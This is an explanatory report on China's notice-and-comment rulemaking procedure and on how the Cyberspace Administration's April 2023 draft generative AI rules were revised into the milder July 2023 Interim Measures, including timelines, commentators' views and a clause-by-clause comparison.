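# China's Draft-for-Comment Practice and the 2023 Generative AI Rules

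## How Chinese ministries publish draft rules for comment

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet content and data regulator, published draft rules for generative AI services and accepted comments until 10 May. The final rules, published in July, were much milder, and the two texts have become a test case for how much outsiders can influence Chinese AI policy.

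The April text was a draft for comment (征求意见稿), the text of a proposed rule that a Chinese authority publishes to invite written opinions before issuing the rule. In the full process, called notice and comment, an authority publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final text. *Diffusion or Abandonment?* (Balla and Xie, 2021) reports that Chinese ministries used this process only occasionally before this century. They took it up after China had promised more openness in economic policymaking as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, and while President Hu Jintao was calling for "scientific and democratic decision-making".

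### Laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules

Apart from local legislation, Chinese legislation has three tiers. The highest consists of laws passed by the national legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee. Administrative regulations (行政法规) rank just below and come from the State Council, China's cabinet. According to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025), except for some defence legislation, a document is an administrative regulation if and only if the State Council promulgates it by an order signed by the Premier.

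Departmental rules (部门规章) are the third tier. The State Council's *法规规章备案审查条例* (2024), a regulation on the review of lower legislation, defines them as rules that ministries, commissions and certain other central agencies make within their own powers, on the basis of laws and of the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. The generative AI rules are departmental rules, although English sources often call them a "regulation". The Chinese title partly indicates the tier, because ministries usually name their rules 规定 (provisions) or 办法 (measures) and are not allowed to use 条例, the usual name for an administrative regulation.

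Because of this difference in rank, a ministry needs a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order before it can use a departmental rule to reduce the rights of citizens and organisations, add to their duties or enlarge its own powers.

### From the annual plan to the signed order

That last limit comes from Article 3 of the Regulations on Procedures for Formulating Rules (规章制定程序条例), which also set out how a ministry makes a departmental rule. The regulations date from 2001, but the State Council (国务院, 2017) revised them in December 2017, and the revised version, in force from 1 May 2018, applied when the CAC drafted its AI rules. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law at the Brookings Institution and Yale, assessed the revision in The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* and divided the rulemaking process into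 four stages.

A rule normally begins as an entry in the ministry's annual plan. A unit inside the ministry applies to have the rule included and explains why it is necessary, which problems it should solve and what its main measures would be (Articles 10 and 11). The ministry's legal office assesses the applications and draws up the plan, which gives each rule's name, drafting unit and completion date. The ministry must then publish the plan, though it need not ask the public what to include (Articles 10 and 12). It can also add a rule during the year if it supplies a further justification (Article 13).

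The public usually first sees a text at the second stage, drafting. Under Article 15, the drafting unit must publish the draft with an explanation and invite comments, unless the law requires secrecy. The comment period must "in general" be at least 30 days. The words "in general" (一般) permit a shorter period, and Horsley points out that the State Council gave no examples of what would justify one. Foreign companies have long wanted 60 to 90 days because they have to translate the draft before they can comment.

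Besides inviting written comments from the public, the drafting unit can hold discussion meetings and expert sessions, or commission outside experts to write the draft (Article 15). It must fully consult other ministries whose responsibilities the rule touches (Article 17). Under Article 16, the unit "shall" hold a public hearing where a rule involves major interests or serious disagreement, weighs heavily on people's rights and duties, attracts wide public concern and needs a hearing. Horsley describes hearings on controversial rules as mandatory, but the article seems to let the drafting unit judge whether one is needed. The unit must announce any hearing 30 days ahead, let participants ask questions and keep a record of what they say.

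In the third stage, the drafting unit sends the draft to the ministry's own legal office for review, along with the compiled comments, the opposing views on the main issues and an explanation of how it dealt with them (Article 18). The office checks whether the text is consistent with higher law, Party policy and existing rules, and whether the drafters handled the opinions they received correctly (Article 19). It can shelve the draft or send it back on listed grounds, which include failure to consult the public (Article 20). It must circulate the draft, or the main questions in it, to relevant agencies, organisations and experts, and may open a second round of public comment, again generally for at least 30 days (Article 21). If other departments object to the main measures or to the division of powers, the legal office tries to broker an agreement and takes the dispute to the ministry's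 leaders if that fails (Article 24). It then rewrites the draft in consultation with the drafting unit (Article 25).

In the fourth stage, the ministry's leadership meets and either approves the rule or holds it back. The legal office then revises the text again to reflect the meeting's comments, and the minister signs the order that promulgates it (Articles 27 and 29). When a subject falls within the powers of two or more departments and is not yet ready for an administrative regulation, the departments must make the rule jointly, and a rule issued by only one of them is void (Article 9). The heads of all the departments sign a joint rule (Article 30). A rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days after publication, with exceptions for national security, monetary matters and cases where delay would hamper enforcement (Article 32). The final AI rules were published on 13 July 2023 and took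 effect on 15 August, which met the 30-day minimum.

Ministries must carry out the Communist Party's line, policies and decisions when they make rules (Article 3). A ministry that writes rules to supplement a law on political matters must report to the Party's central leadership or to the Party committee or group at its own level. For rules on major economic and social matters, it must report to the Party committee or group at its own level (Article 4). Horsley notes that Party organs already had this role by convention and under unpublished instructions, and that the 2017 revision wrote it into state law. She suggests that the Party may want to oversee policy more than to shape the details, but she calls its insertion into state law "a disturbing trend" for the rule of law.

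Between the draft and the final rule, the text passes through the drafting unit, other ministries, the legal office, the leadership meeting and sometimes a Party body, and any of them can change it. Public comments feed into the same revisions. Comparing the two versions alone therefore can't show whether a clause was softened because a company's comment was persuasive or because another ministry raised an objection that no outsider saw.

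### What the ministry must tell the people who commented

A published record could help distinguish between those explanations, but the 2018 procedure does not provide for one. A ministry has no duty to publish the comments it receives, to tell the public how it used them, or to keep a docket, the American term for a permanent public file of the materials behind a rule. Horsley found the lack of a public explanation "particularly disappointing" because the Party and the State Council had both endorsed giving commenters feedback, and because drafters already have to write an internal account for the legal office of how they handled opinions.

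Enforcement is weak too. Article 2 makes a rule void if the ministry breached the procedure in making it, but citizens cannot challenge the content of a regulation in court. They can write to the State Council to suggest that it review a rule that conflicts with higher law (Article 35). According to Horsley, they can also sue over procedural failures that infringe their rights, but Horsley was unsure whether a court would find the 30-day requirement concrete enough to support such a case.

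In *行政机关如何回应公众意见？* ("How should administrative agencies respond to public comments?"), Shen Kui (沈岿), a law professor at Peking University, wrote that China had no settled system for replies and looked to American practice for lessons. The US federal Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency only to consider the comments and include in the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose. In practice, agencies do much more. If there are few comments, they may answer each one. Otherwise they sort them, answer the important points, give reasons and describe what they changed. Shen attributes this mainly to judicial review, since a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has failed to deal reasonably with a significant objection. As a result, American readers can usually follow an argument from comment to reply to final text.

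American commenters do not necessarily get their way more often than Chinese ones. *Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which public input in the United States, more often than not, had no association with major changes to a rule, and one legal scholar has compared the American process to Kabuki theatre. The better-supported difference between the two countries is in what a reader can find out afterwards.

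### What studies of the practice have found

Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, has done much of the quantitative research on this practice with various co-authors. For their 2021 paper, Balla and Xie audited the websites of 24 central ministries and 31 provincial-level governments in 2014 and again in 2021, looking for pages that showed draft laws or regulations and let people respond. The practice spread between the two audits, even though Chinese officials often drop a predecessor's reforms and Xi Jinping was concentrating power in those years. It retreated only in ministries with politically sensitive portfolios, such as public security and ethnic affairs. At both dates, governments disclosed little about the feedback they had received. In an earlier study that ran to 2016, Balla and Xie followed the Ministry of Commerce and the Guangzhou city government.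 There too, the process was more consistently successful at making government transparent than at getting the public to take part.

In their 2022 paper, Balla and colleagues examined whether Chinese government bodies respond to public comments on drafts. They searched 58 government websites and found 16 organisations that posted both comments (in full or in summary) and responses. Only two of the 26 ministries they checked, the Ministry of Transport and the central bank, did so. The CAC was not one of the 26. They then collected all 1,233 consultations still online from the 16 organisations, dating from 2004 to 2020. Local governments had run 86 percent of these.

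The organisation published some response in 599 of these consultations, or 49 percent. In the rest, it did not disclose whether it had received any comments. Where the organisation reported the number of comments, more than half of consultations had drawn seven or fewer, and only four had drawn more than a thousand. Comment periods averaged 22 days, but this does not show that breaches of the 30-day norm were widespread, since most of the data come from local governments and many of the consultations predate 2018.

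Of 382 government responses that expressed agreement or disagreement, 72 percent accepted all or most of the comments, and 63 percent gave reasons. Agreement was less common in replies to individual comments, which seven local governments had posted. Of the 594 such replies that took a side, 40 percent agreed with the comment, 49 percent disagreed, and the rest partly agreed and partly disagreed. Governments disagreed more often with comments that recommended changing a specific provision than with other comments, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On average, ministries took 42 days longer to respond than local governments, wrote 626 fewer characters and agreed less.

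In spring 2019 the Ministry of Transport took comments for a month on safety rules for river traffic. It received 221 and announced that it planned to adopt 53 and reject 167. It also listed the broad topics that people had raised. The ministry is one of the two most forthcoming in the sample, but a reader still cannot tell from such a notice which clause changed at whose request.

Nobody has measured how often comments change draft rules across Chinese rulemaking, so there is no usable base rate to compare with the 2023 AI rules. Balla and colleagues did not compare drafts with final versions, and they warn that expressions of agreement may be "merely window dressing". They also regard their results as roughly an upper limit, because the 16 organisations are the ones that disclose most. The best evidence of real influence that they cite is Yoel Kornreich's 2019 case study of the health care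 reform that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, put online in 2008. The more comments asked for a given revision, the more likely the government was to make it. This suggests that comments had some influence, but officials may have noticed the most obvious flaws without help. The reform also attracted tens of thousands of comments, while a typical consultation receives seven.

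### The revision of 2026

On 15 May 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed a revised procedure for making administrative regulations, which rank above ministry rules. The revision took effect on 1 July. Under the previous version, NPC Observer explains, a drafting agency generally had to take public comments for at least 30 days unless the State Council decided against consultation.

A Ministry of Justice official explained the changes in an interview that Zhang (2026) reported for the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Drafters must now seek views broadly from companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce, as well as from agencies, organisations and citizens, and they are to widen the "orderly" channels for public participation in legislation. The official announced no change to the length of comment periods and no duty to reply to comments, so on this account the revision leaves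 the old gap in accountability.

Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) also describes a fast track for regulations that the Party and state urgently need and the public eagerly awaits, provided that their scope is limited and there is no significant dispute about them. It is unclear whether the time saved may come out of the comment period. The Ministry of Justice sought comment on a draft of this revision from 5 June to 5 July 2025. In NPC Observer's summary of that draft, the fast track was for "important" regulations, with no mention of limited scope or absence of dispute, so the ministry seems to have narrowed the clause after the consultation. The official gave no reason for the narrowing in the interview, so outsiders can only guess at it, as described above.

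Departmental rules have their own procedure, which appears to be unchanged. The State Council still referred to the Regulations on Procedures for Formulating Rules by name when it defined departmental rules in 2024. In November 2026 the State Council (国务院, 2026) amended 14 administrative regulations and repealed four, partly to bring them into line with the new procedure, but at least twelve of the 14 concern other subjects, such as archives, earthquake monitoring and water conservation. A ministry that publishes a draft today is therefore most likely working under the same Article 15 that applied to the CAC in 2023.

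## How the 2023 rules were drafted, debated and approved

The CAC already had rules that covered AI-generated text when it published its draft for comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft). These were the deep synthesis rules, which govern AI-generated and AI-altered media and had been in force for only three months.

### Why the CAC wrote new rules

The CAC and two other agencies signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022. Five days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most detailed English account of what followed is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to Sheehan, CAC officials judged the new rules insufficient because they had designed them around deepfakes. The rules relied mainly on labels, which help viewers who might mistake a fake video for a real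 one but do much less to address the text of a chatbot that can discuss anything. The rules also covered only services provided over the internet, so they did not apply to generative AI systems that ran offline.

This account is Sheehan's reconstruction. In its notice of 11 April 2023, the CAC gave no reason for a second rule beyond promoting the technology's "healthy development and standardized application".

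The Chinese authorities acted against ChatGPT before they had a draft of the new rules. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep it off their platforms, according to press reports cited in Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Meanwhile, Chinese companies were hurrying to release their own products. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March. *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes the April draft as following both the ChatGPT sensation and this "scramble".

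Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University doubts that the draft was a hurried reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about four weeks earlier. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), Kawashima (川島, 2025) argues that the text shows wide research into how developers build and adjust these models, and that the CAC probably began work once it saw the gap that ChatGPT had exposed. If ChatGPT was the trigger, the drafters had at most 132 days to prepare the draft.

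The April draft also extended two existing CAC requirements to generative AI. One was the algorithm filing, a duty to register an algorithm and details of its training and use. The other, from an older rule, was a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It is not publicly known who wrote the draft, but Sheehan reports that the CAC often brings in experts from think tanks attached to other ministries when it drafts AI rules.

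### From the draft to the signed order

The CAC put the 21-article draft on its website on 11 April and accepted comments until 10 May (Cao, 2023, *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation*). The comment period lasted 30 days, counting the first and last days, which is the normal minimum.

The CAC adopted the final rules, the Interim Measures, on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. The preamble to the official text records their approval at the CAC's 12th office meeting of 2023. The CAC's staff had only eight full working days between the deadline and the meeting to finish processing the comments and complete the legal review. They may have started revising while comments were still arriving, which the procedure does not forbid.

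Another 48 days passed before the order that promulgated the rules, which bears the date 10 July. The heads of seven agencies signed it, in this order:

1. the CAC
2. the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)
3. the Ministry of Education
4. the Ministry of Science and Technology
5. the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
6. the Ministry of Public Security
7. the National Radio and Television Administration

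No outsider knows whether the text changed during those 48 days, because the CAC has not published the version that its leadership meeting approved. The preamble records the other six agencies' consent but gives a date only for the CAC's approval. The other agencies could have agreed to the text before 23 May and taken until July to sign it, or one of them could have made its consent conditional on further changes. The procedure allows revisions between the leadership meeting and the signature.

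Other AI policy work went on during the same weeks. On 6 June the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which listed an AI law. Between May and July the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published two lists of 48 planned standards, three of them on generative AI. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, suggest that industry policies and standards of this kind may have influenced some changes to the rules.

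The CAC published the final text on its website at 3 p.m. on 13 July. (Some accounts give 10 July, which is the date of the order.) Jia and Wang (2023) noted in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that on 12 July Premier Li Qiang had encouraged the big technology companies and the NDRC had endorsed a number of their projects. The rules took effect on 15 August. About two weeks earlier, Apple had removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese app store, on official orders according to Angela Zhang.

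### How objections reached the CAC

The CAC's notice invited "the public" to comment and set no further limits on who could do so. People could comment through the Ministry of Justice's website, by email, or by letter to the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau in Beijing. On LessWrong, an English-language forum where many users discuss AI risk, someone posted a machine translation of the draft and recommended that everyone email a comment, while calling the draft "totally reasonable consumer protection regulation".

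The CAC does not appear to have published any comments it received, or even a tally like the Ministry of Transport's, and the order promulgating the rules does not mention the consultation. Researchers studying the generative AI rules have therefore had to rely on what people said in public.

Two days before the comment deadline, China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, published the views of experts it had invited to discuss the draft. In *Time to specify AI service management norms*, Liu Feng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) mostly supported regulation and asked for technical, legal and ethical standards that would balance technological development against social interests. The next day, an associate professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law wrote in China Daily (2023) that the draft was likely to load the industry with "heavy transaction and social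 costs". The professor wanted the CAC to discuss how much responsibility companies should bear and how far the supervisors' powers should reach, and hoped that the final version would lower the industry's costs. A state newspaper could evidently print criticism of a central regulator's draft, at least when the criticism concerned costs and liability.

Yirong Sun of New York University and Jingxian Zeng of the University of Hong Kong wrote *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023) after comments had closed and before the final text appeared. The paper describes a proposal by seven Chinese scholars to require a security assessment only from services that can actually sway public opinion or mobilise people. The draft had presumed that every service could, but the final rules include the proposed limit. This is about the closest match between a public proposal and the final text in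 this case, though others may well have asked for the same thing.

A 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes "unprecedented pushback" against the draft from China's AI policy community. Scholars and researchers held roundtables and published articles suggesting specific changes, many of which, according to the history, were reflected in the final version. Just before that version came out, Sheehan also described an active debate in workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying.

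Individual scholars' requests are harder to identify. Sheehan names several people who stand out in China's AI governance debates generally, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, but does not attribute particular comments on the draft to them. Zhang Linghan's article in the business magazine *Caijing*, which the Carnegie history cites, appeared on 14 July, the day after the rules. It explains six highlights of the finished text under the slogan "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", but is not evidence of what Zhang Linghan had proposed in the spring.

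The Chinese law firm Han Kun also published an analysis of the April draft with its own suggestions, according to the firm's July comparison of the draft and final rules. In a second article that month, *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), Han Kun (2023) wrote that the final rules had widely absorbed public feedback. The firm was an experienced reader, but without published comments it could only compare the changes with the criticisms it knew about.

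Companies' part in the debate is less well documented. The Carnegie history names Baidu as the leading example of a large technology company that "quietly lobbied" for changes similar to those the scholars wanted. The only source cited for this is a newspaper report on Ernie Bot's launch on 16 March, almost four weeks before the draft existed, so it can't document lobbying over the draft. The claim is still plausible, since Baidu had a chatbot waiting for wider release. In their later article, Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies whose feedback appears to have shaped the final text. They too rely partly on public statements, so they hedge the claim.

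Sun and Zeng also credit research institutes affiliated with government bodies such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The best known of that ministry's institutes is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Sheehan reports that its experts have worked closely with the CAC on AI governance. In 2023 CAICT also introduced China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products. More than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase, helped draft them. A company in that group could tell government experts about its difficulties without filing a comment, and the experts could pass this information to the CAC directly or through their ministry, which later signed the rules. Nobody has shown that a particular change came about this way, but the emails and letters were probably only part of the feedback the CAC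 received.

### The CAC's two earlier AI rules

The CAC had made two sets of AI rules before this one. The first covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, and the second covers deep synthesis. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, gives the draft and signature dates for both, and Kawashima adds the dates the CAC adopted them.

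| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| CAC adoption | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 | 23 May 2023 |
| Signature | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Days from draft to adoption | 81 | 279 | 42 |
| Days from adoption to signature | 45 | 22 | 48 |
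| Days from draft to signature | 126 | 301 | 90 |
| Agencies besides the CAC | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the three months between draft and final text "unusually quick". The generative AI rules were the quickest of the three sets of rules, but the recommendation algorithm rules took only 36 days longer. Only the deep synthesis rules took much longer. All of the time saved in 2023 came before the CAC adopted the rules. It then waited 48 days for six other agencies, slightly longer than it had waited for three in 2021. That delay is weak evidence of a late dispute between ministries, because collecting six consents could easily take that long.

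The CAC published all three drafts alone, and other agencies signed only the final texts. Sheehan says the CAC usually writes the draft itself, then brings in other bodies as co-signatories to win their support and help with enforcement. The other ministries may still have seen the drafts early, through the consultation that the procedure requires. The extra signatures in July 2023 were therefore routine, but the choice of agencies was less so. The industry and public security ministries had signed both earlier rules. The NDRC, whose second place on the list has drawn much comment, had signed neither, nor had the education ministry, the science ministry or the broadcasting regulator. The market regulator, which had signed the recommendation algorithm rules, did not sign the 2023 rules.

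The earlier rules also had a much longer history before their drafts appeared. Sheehan traces the concerns behind them to 2017–2020, when outsiders could influence the rules while officials were still deciding what to regulate. Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the CAC put it in the title of the rules. In 2020, a magazine exposé about food delivery workers described how an algorithm set their routes and deadlines. The public outcry led to protections for such workers in the recommendation algorithm rules. The CAC published its draft generative AI rules on 11 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Companies and scholars had little time to make their case beforehand, which may be one reason so much of the argument took place after the draft was published.

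## What changed between the April draft and the July rules

The Interim Measures have 24 articles, three more than the April draft. Many of the changes are to a single verb and can easily be lost in English translation. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of the draft for DigiChina that includes the Chinese text. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces a widely used translation of the final rules by China Law Translate. That translation is mostly reliable, but it keeps "race" among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, although the official Chinese text dropped that word (种族) and added health.

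| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public (Art. 2) | Serving the public; in-house development and use exempt (Art. 2) | Narrower and clearer |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee (保证) its truth and accuracy (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to increase (增强) them (Art. 7) | Effort replaces guarantee |
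| Outputs | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures to improve (提高) accuracy (Art. 4) | Effort replaces guarantee |
| Security assessment | Every public service must apply for one (申报) before launch (Art. 6) | Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people must carry one out (开展) (Art. 17) | Fewer services |
| Bad outputs | Filter them and prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove illegal content, retrain or otherwise correct, report (Art. 14) | No deadline, but a duty to report |
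| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No clause | Looser |
| Real names | Required (Art. 9) | No clause | Other rules still require them |
| Responsibility for content | Provider, including through an API (Art. 5) | Same (Arts. 9 and 22) | Kept |
| Fines set by the rules | 10,000–100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) | Fines only under other laws |
| Foreign services | No clause | CAC can have access blocked (Art. 20) | New |

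### Where the rules became milder

In DigiChina's English translation, Article 2 of the draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and also to public services. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in the DigiChina forum that it would be "ambitious and unusual" to hold researchers to the draft's standards. She also noted that the later articles addressed only providers. This contradiction is weaker in the original Chinese, which has no "and" between the two halves of the sentence in Article 2. It more naturally means that the rules covered anyone who developed or used these products to serve the public.

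The final Article 2 no longer mentions research and development in the sentence on scope, and it exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The draft probably did not cover most of this activity anyway, so the exemption did more to clarify the scope of the rules than to reduce obligations.

Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, had asked in the forum whether "the public" meant only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses. The final rules exempt a company whose own staff use a model, but they still do not define "the public". Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported exempting supply between organisations too. Inside Privacy (2023), Covington's blog, warned that a developer could still fall under the rules if its business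 client made the model available to Chinese users.

Toner worried more about the draft's demands on training data, which required providers to be able to guarantee the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Toner thought this might push Chinese teams to build better filters, but expected that it would mostly hinder them from assembling datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals. The Interim Measures keep all four qualities but require a provider only to take "effective measures" to increase them and improve its data overall, so an error in the dataset no longer amounts to a breach by itself. Neither version specifies how a provider should prove compliance.

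The July rules dropped the sentence that made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, as the Library of Congress' *China*, a summary from July 2023, reports. But Article 7 still requires data from lawful sources, and it now extends that requirement to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products.

The draft treated outputs in much the same way, requiring whatever a model generated to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that models learn patterns in text and cannot tell truth from falsehood. Chen also asked whether an incomplete answer would count as true. Sheehan, in the same forum, thought the requirement made sense for language models but not for images. The final Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent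 and its output more accurate and reliable. The reference to service type deals with Sheehan's point, because an image generator and a medical chatbot can now face different expectations.

The July rules kept a separate ban on false information but narrowed it. The draft prohibited "false information" (虚假信息), while the final text lists "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息) among the content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The final text also omits the draft's ban on content that might disturb economic or social order.

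Under the draft, every provider had to apply to the national CAC for a security assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final rules requires an assessment only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a limit that seven Chinese scholars had proposed. The quoted phrase comes from rules that the CAC issued in 2018, which Creemers (2018) translated into English in *Translation*. The 2018 rules cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and similar services, and anything else that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can incite people to particular activities. A provider assesses itself or hires a third party, then submits a report to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review it.

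Jia and Wang noticed that the final rules dropped the word "before" from the assessment clause. The omission probably makes little difference, because the final rules refer to "relevant state provisions" and the 2018 rules require the report before a new service goes online. The change from "apply for" to "carry out" matters more, though officials still review the result.

It is less clear how many services escaped the assessment, since a chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not obviously a forum or a channel for public opinion. But many companies have gone through the official procedures, so the narrower wording has clearly not confined regulation to a handful of large platforms. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed algorithm filings by 4 September 2023, noting that some may have done so voluntarily. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had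 completed filings under the Interim Measures, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The July rules also dropped the three-month deadline for preventing a repeat of bad outputs, which Luo and Dan had listed among the practical difficulties. Commentators disagree about what remains. Sun and Zeng write that Article 14 "merely" requires providers to stop generating illegal content, stop transmitting it, remove it and report it. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, find that the rules still include retraining. The Chinese text supports this reading, since Article 14 requires providers to correct the problem through "measures such as model optimisation training" (采取模型优化训练等措施进行整改). In both versions retraining is an example of a remedy, so a provider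 could use another method that worked.

What triggers the duty also changed, which Sun and Zeng's summary partly obscures. The draft's duty applied to any output that failed to meet the rules, including output that was merely untrue. The final duty applies only to "illegal content" (违法内容), which the rules do not define.

Several smaller burdens became lighter:

- Providers had to keep all users from relying too heavily on generated content or becoming addicted to it. The final rules require this only for minors.
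- The ban on profiling users from what they type is gone. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, think the revised article leaves providers more room to improve their models with user input. The Personal Information Protection Law still applies, and a new clause forbids collecting unnecessary personal information.
- A provider had to suspend or cut off users who broke the law or offended against business ethics or social morality, for example by sending spam. It now has to act only against illegal activity, and it can start with a warning.
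- The draft's own fines, at most about US$14,000, would have applied where no higher law set a penalty and the provider refused to correct a violation or the case was serious. The final rules allow only a suspension of the service in those cases, where the draft also allowed termination.

Despite the last change, regulators can still penalize violations under Article 21, which still requires them to look first to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

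### Real names

Article 9 of the draft required users to give their real identities. The final rules contain no such clause, and Jia and Wang concluded on the day of publication that people could now apparently use the services anonymously. However, Article 9 of AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires providers to verify users' identities by phone number, identity card or similar means, and forbids them to let unverified users publish information. The provisions' definition of deep synthesis expressly includes question-and-answer dialogue, so it covers online chatbots.

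Duan and colleagues also warned that real-name duties might persist under other rules. For ordinary online chatbots, the real-name requirement that the CAC deleted duplicated one in the deep synthesis rules. The deletion still matters for products that run offline, which those rules do not cover.

### What stayed

The political requirements on content barely changed. The April draft required generated content to "reflect" (体现) socialist core values, and the final text requires providers and users to "uphold" (坚持) them. The list of prohibited content still includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, and it now also covers content that harms national security, the country's image or social stability. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University had observed in the forum that such lists, and making service providers liable, echoed the CAC's earlier rules for online content.

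Responsibility for content also stayed with the provider. Toner had singled out the draft's rule that companies offering models through an API were responsible for everything their models generated, even when a problem came from a client's app design or failure to restrict users. Toner called this "appealingly simple" but doubted that it would work in practice and wondered whether it would survive the consultation. The July rules kept this approach. Article 22 still counts a company that offers its service through an API as a provider, and Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of "producers of online information content".

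That label is at least more familiar. Sun and Zeng explain that it comes from CAC rules of 2019, while the draft's "generated content producer" was a new and undefined term. It still fits awkwardly, since the 2019 rules were written for people who make and publish content, and a chatbot writes what its users request. The Interim Measures also do not divide responsibility between a model's developer and the company that builds an app on it. The CAC has since let apps that directly call an already filed model register with a local office instead of filing, and 955 had done so by the end of October 2026, but registration does not settle who is responsible for a bad output.

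The final rules kept the intellectual property limits but shifted their focus from what is in the dataset to what the provider does with it. Under the draft, training data could not "contain" infringing content, a condition Toner found opaque because the copyright status of scraped text is often unclear. The final rules instead forbid the provider to infringe other people's rights when it trains a model, but leave open whether training on copyrighted text is an infringement.

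### What the final rules added

The July rules added duties to report illegal content and users who engage in illegal activities to the authorities, and to keep records. For an online chatbot, these additions mostly restate existing law. The deep synthesis rules already required providers to report illegal content and to warn or restrict the users concerned. They also contained nearly the same duty as the July rules to set up a complaints channel, publish time limits and tell people the outcome.

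Commentators disagree about what the final rules require of providers during inspections. Article 17 of the draft required providers to supply information on request, including descriptions of their training data, annotation rules and basic algorithms. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 of the final rules as stricter because, in their view, it explicitly requires companies to hand over the training data and algorithms themselves. Inside Privacy instead describes a duty to explain them.

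The Chinese text favours Inside Privacy's reading. The provider must "give an explanation" (予以说明) of the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. It must also provide "necessary" technical, data and other support. An inspector might use the support clause to ask for samples of the data, or perhaps more, so companies cannot rule out having to show data. But the article sets no general requirement to hand over a training set. The support clause closely follows the deep synthesis rules, and Article 19 also requires officials to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

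A provider must also sign a service agreement with registered users. Cai and Zhu expect providers to use these agreements to pass compliance risks on to users. Sun and Zeng point out that this has limits, because the same article keeps the provider responsible as the content producer. The Interim Measures extend the content rules to people who use the services, but the penalties specific to the rules apply only to providers. Users who break the law face penalties under other legislation.

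Article 20 is new in substance. If a service from outside mainland China breaks Chinese law or the Interim Measures, the CAC is to notify other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Luo and Dan had asked whether the draft covered foreign companies that did not target the Chinese market. The final article covers any foreign service that reaches China, whether or not it targets that market. Duan and colleagues add that a Chinese company that embeds a foreign model in a public product must itself comply and can be penalized if it does not.

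The rest of the new material promotes the industry. The draft had one such article, encouraging domestic innovation, international cooperation and the preferential use of secure software and computing resources. The final rules commit the state to "inclusive and prudent" supervision that varies with the type and level of risk. They also encourage home-grown chips, shared computing power, platforms for public training data and Chinese participation in writing international rules. These articles set no budget or deadline and give companies no enforceable rights, but officials in the other ministries can cite them when arguing for leniency or support.

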